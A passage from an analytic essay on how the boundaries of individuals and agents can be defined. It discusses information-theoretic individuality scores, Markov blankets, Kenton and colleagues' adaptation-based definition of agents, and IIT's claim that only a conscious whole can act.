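where I stands for mutual information. A\* measures how well the system's present state predicts its next one. They call this organismal individuality. A measures how much the system's state adds to the prediction for someone who already knows the environment, and they call it colonial individuality. It suits things like microbes, whose persistence depends on constant interaction with their surroundings.

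An investigator can calculate these scores for every way of dividing the world into a system and an environment. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* counts 2ⁿ − 2 such divisions for n variables, or 1,022 for ten. Krakauer and colleagues show that neither score ever falls when the system grows, so the highest score does not pick out an individual. They say a precise boundary would require adding a penalty for size.

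The boundary then depends on the cost. Suppose that three units have nothing to do with one another, and that their own present states predict 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 bits of their next states:

| Rule | Units selected |
|---|---|
| Highest A\* | All three (1.6 bits) |
| Highest A\* after subtracting 0.4 bits per unit | The first two (0.6 bits) |
| Highest A\* per unit | The first alone (0.9 bits) |

Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025), in *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, divided the organismal score by group size. They simulated an ecosystem in which a species' success depends on which others are present, with 10,000 runs at each mutation rate. For mutation rates up to 0.03, groups of five or six species had the highest average score. At 0.04, groups of three scored highest, and at 0.042 and 0.045, single species did. Beyond about 0.05, no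 species lasted.

These results suggest that the level at which individuals exist can depend on conditions, which no fixed definition of an organism would reveal. However, they concern the best size for a group and do not show which species belong to a particular group. A different correction for size could also change the best size.

Under a rule that identifies individuals by how much their futures depend on their own states, a cell could also become an individual and stop being one within a single cell cycle. *Community First Theory* reports measurements of *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled organism, as its cells divided. At first, 97% of the cells were strongly coupled to their siblings. By the middle phase, when there were eight cells, 27% had futures that depended almost entirely on their own states. Some of the coupling returned before the next division.

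Persistence is also not the same as agency. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) discusses Orseau and Ring's suggestion to choose a "heart" pattern in a simulated world and rate an agent by how long it protects that pattern. The paper points out that protecting the heart is trivial in a world where nothing changes. A rock's current state is also a good predictor of its future. Semantic information may be a better measure, because a rock needs almost no information about its surroundings to last. But *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* acknowledges that the result also depends on the starting probabilities, which generally reflect a scientist's "subjective" choices.

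A rule that combines several measures still requires a choice. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) defines an agent by the boundary and internal description that together maximize one score for intelligence and another for consciousness. If one boundary scores higher on intelligence and another on consciousness, someone has to decide how much each score counts. The paper calls identifying the system a "modelling decision".

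### Markov blankets

A boundary can also be defined without a maximum, as a Markov blanket is. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, so that someone who knows the blanket's state learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. Supporters of the free energy principle, which Karl Friston developed, describe living things as systems that maintain such a boundary. On this view, a living thing must in effect infer the causes of the signals that reach its boundary in order to survive.

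Cooke (2021), in *What Is Consciousness?*, compares theories of this kind with IIT. On the theory Cooke favours, all living systems are conscious because they all make such inferences. An organism and each of its cells are then conscious at the same time, and neither excludes the other. Because blankets can nest, an account of agents based on them would allow both a person and the cells inside that person to be agents.

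Blankets are too common, however, to determine a boundary by themselves. In the example of the coins, A is a blanket between B and C, because someone who already knows A learns nothing more about C from B. But B is equally a blanket between A and C. In a row of dominoes that can only knock over their neighbours, each domino in the middle separates those on its left from those on its right. Finding agents requires a further condition, such as that the system actively maintains itself, and what counts as an agent then depends mostly on that condition.

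Kearney describes a related criticism that the free energy principle is too general, and its predictions too similar to those of other theories, to be falsifiable. Friston has answered that the principle is mathematics, so falsifying it is not clearly the aim. That may be a fair defence of the mathematics, but if it applies to dominoes as well as dogs, it cannot by itself determine which boundaries belong to agents.

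### Looking for systems that would adapt

Kenton and colleagues start from goals and define agents as "systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world" differently. In their example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares, with a 90% chance that cheese is on the right and a 10% chance that it is on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends only 75% of the time. Trying to go right gives it a 70% chance of finding the cheese, and trying to go left gives it 30%. If the cheese were moved so that it was usually on the left, and the mouse learned this, it would try to go left instead. A rock blocking a pipe would not adapt if the pipe became wider, so it is not an agent.

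Like IIT, this method relies on interventions, but it tests something much closer to agency. An algorithm uses the results to identify which variables are decisions, which are the goals they serve, and which decisions belong to the same agent. Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm recovers the correct model under certain assumptions.

Under this definition, an existing thermostat is not an agent, because it would not adapt if its heater began to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do that, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. That agent's boundary includes the designers' work, which may have ended years before.

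The results also depend on which variables the model includes. Kenton and colleagues describe a learning system with two components, a critic that estimates how good each action would be and an actor that uses those estimates to choose actions. A detailed model of this system contains two agents with different goals, while a model with fewer variables contains only one. They regard both models as accurate, but a rule that forbids overlap would have to reject one of them. In another example, the algorithm wrongly merges a human and a robot that share a goal into a single agent, and they hope to correct this mistake.

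Abel and colleagues conclude more generally from cases like these that any measurement of agency depends on a reference frame. An observer has to decide where the boundary is, which variables could be the source of an action, what counts as a meaningful goal and what counts as adapting. For instance, a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have that as its goal. Abel and colleagues think each of these choices is arbitrary.

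They show that observers have to choose, but not that every choice is equally good. Measuring temperature also requires choosing what to measure and how, and some choices turned out to be much better than others. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest comparing frames by how well they predict or explain. A maximizing rule is one proposal for how to choose, so the existence of many possible boundaries does not refute it.

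A maximizing rule for agents lacks a reason for its measure. The argument from experience to φs may be weak, but it begins with something the measure must explain. People identify agents by their behaviour, and no comparable starting point shows that an agent must be one definite set of units. Choosing a frame for its predictive power is sensible in practice, but it makes the boundary depend on what someone wants to predict.

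### The defence that only a real whole can act

IIT's proponents could reply that this gets the order backwards, because something must exist before it can act. Tononi and colleagues argue that only what exists can cause, and in their ontology only complexes exist. They describe a freely willed action as a series of experiences in which a person imagines alternatives, considers reasons, decides, and controls the movement. On their view, the person causes the action, not the person's neurons, and a computer that simulated the person's brain could not act because it would not truly exist as a whole.

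*What we are is more than what we do* makes a similar claim about goals. It accepts that robots and self-driving cars already show features of agency and goal-directed behaviour, but argues that true goals must have meaning for the agent itself, and so must be part of its own causal structure. On this account, when people say that a thermostat wants the room to be warmer, the goal exists only in their description.

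This defence would justify a measure for agents after all, because an agent's boundary would be the boundary of a conscious whole. Unlike the other approaches, it also considers whether anything matters to the system. If nothing does, it is reasonable to ask in what sense the system's goals are its own.

But the 2020 animat study suggests that the causes of an action can lie partly outside the boundary of the whole. Albantakis and colleagues traced one move to the left, which required one motor to be on and the other off. At the level of the gates, they found separate causes for the two motor states but none for their combination. At the level of the boxes, they found a cause for the combination, which supports their claim that larger units can explain an action better than their parts. That cause was the state of one sensor together with two of the three core units, although by their own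 analysis the sensor is outside the core. A defender could call the sensor a mere trigger and say that the core acted, but this would separate what the causal analysis treats as one cause.

The defence also narrows the meaning of "agent". Firms, thermostats and the seven perfect animats without a complex would no longer qualify, although their behaviour would be as predictable from their apparent goals as before. Anyone who designs, regulates or competes with such systems would still need to know what belongs to each system, and the exclusion postulate would not help because it would treat each one as a collection of smaller things.
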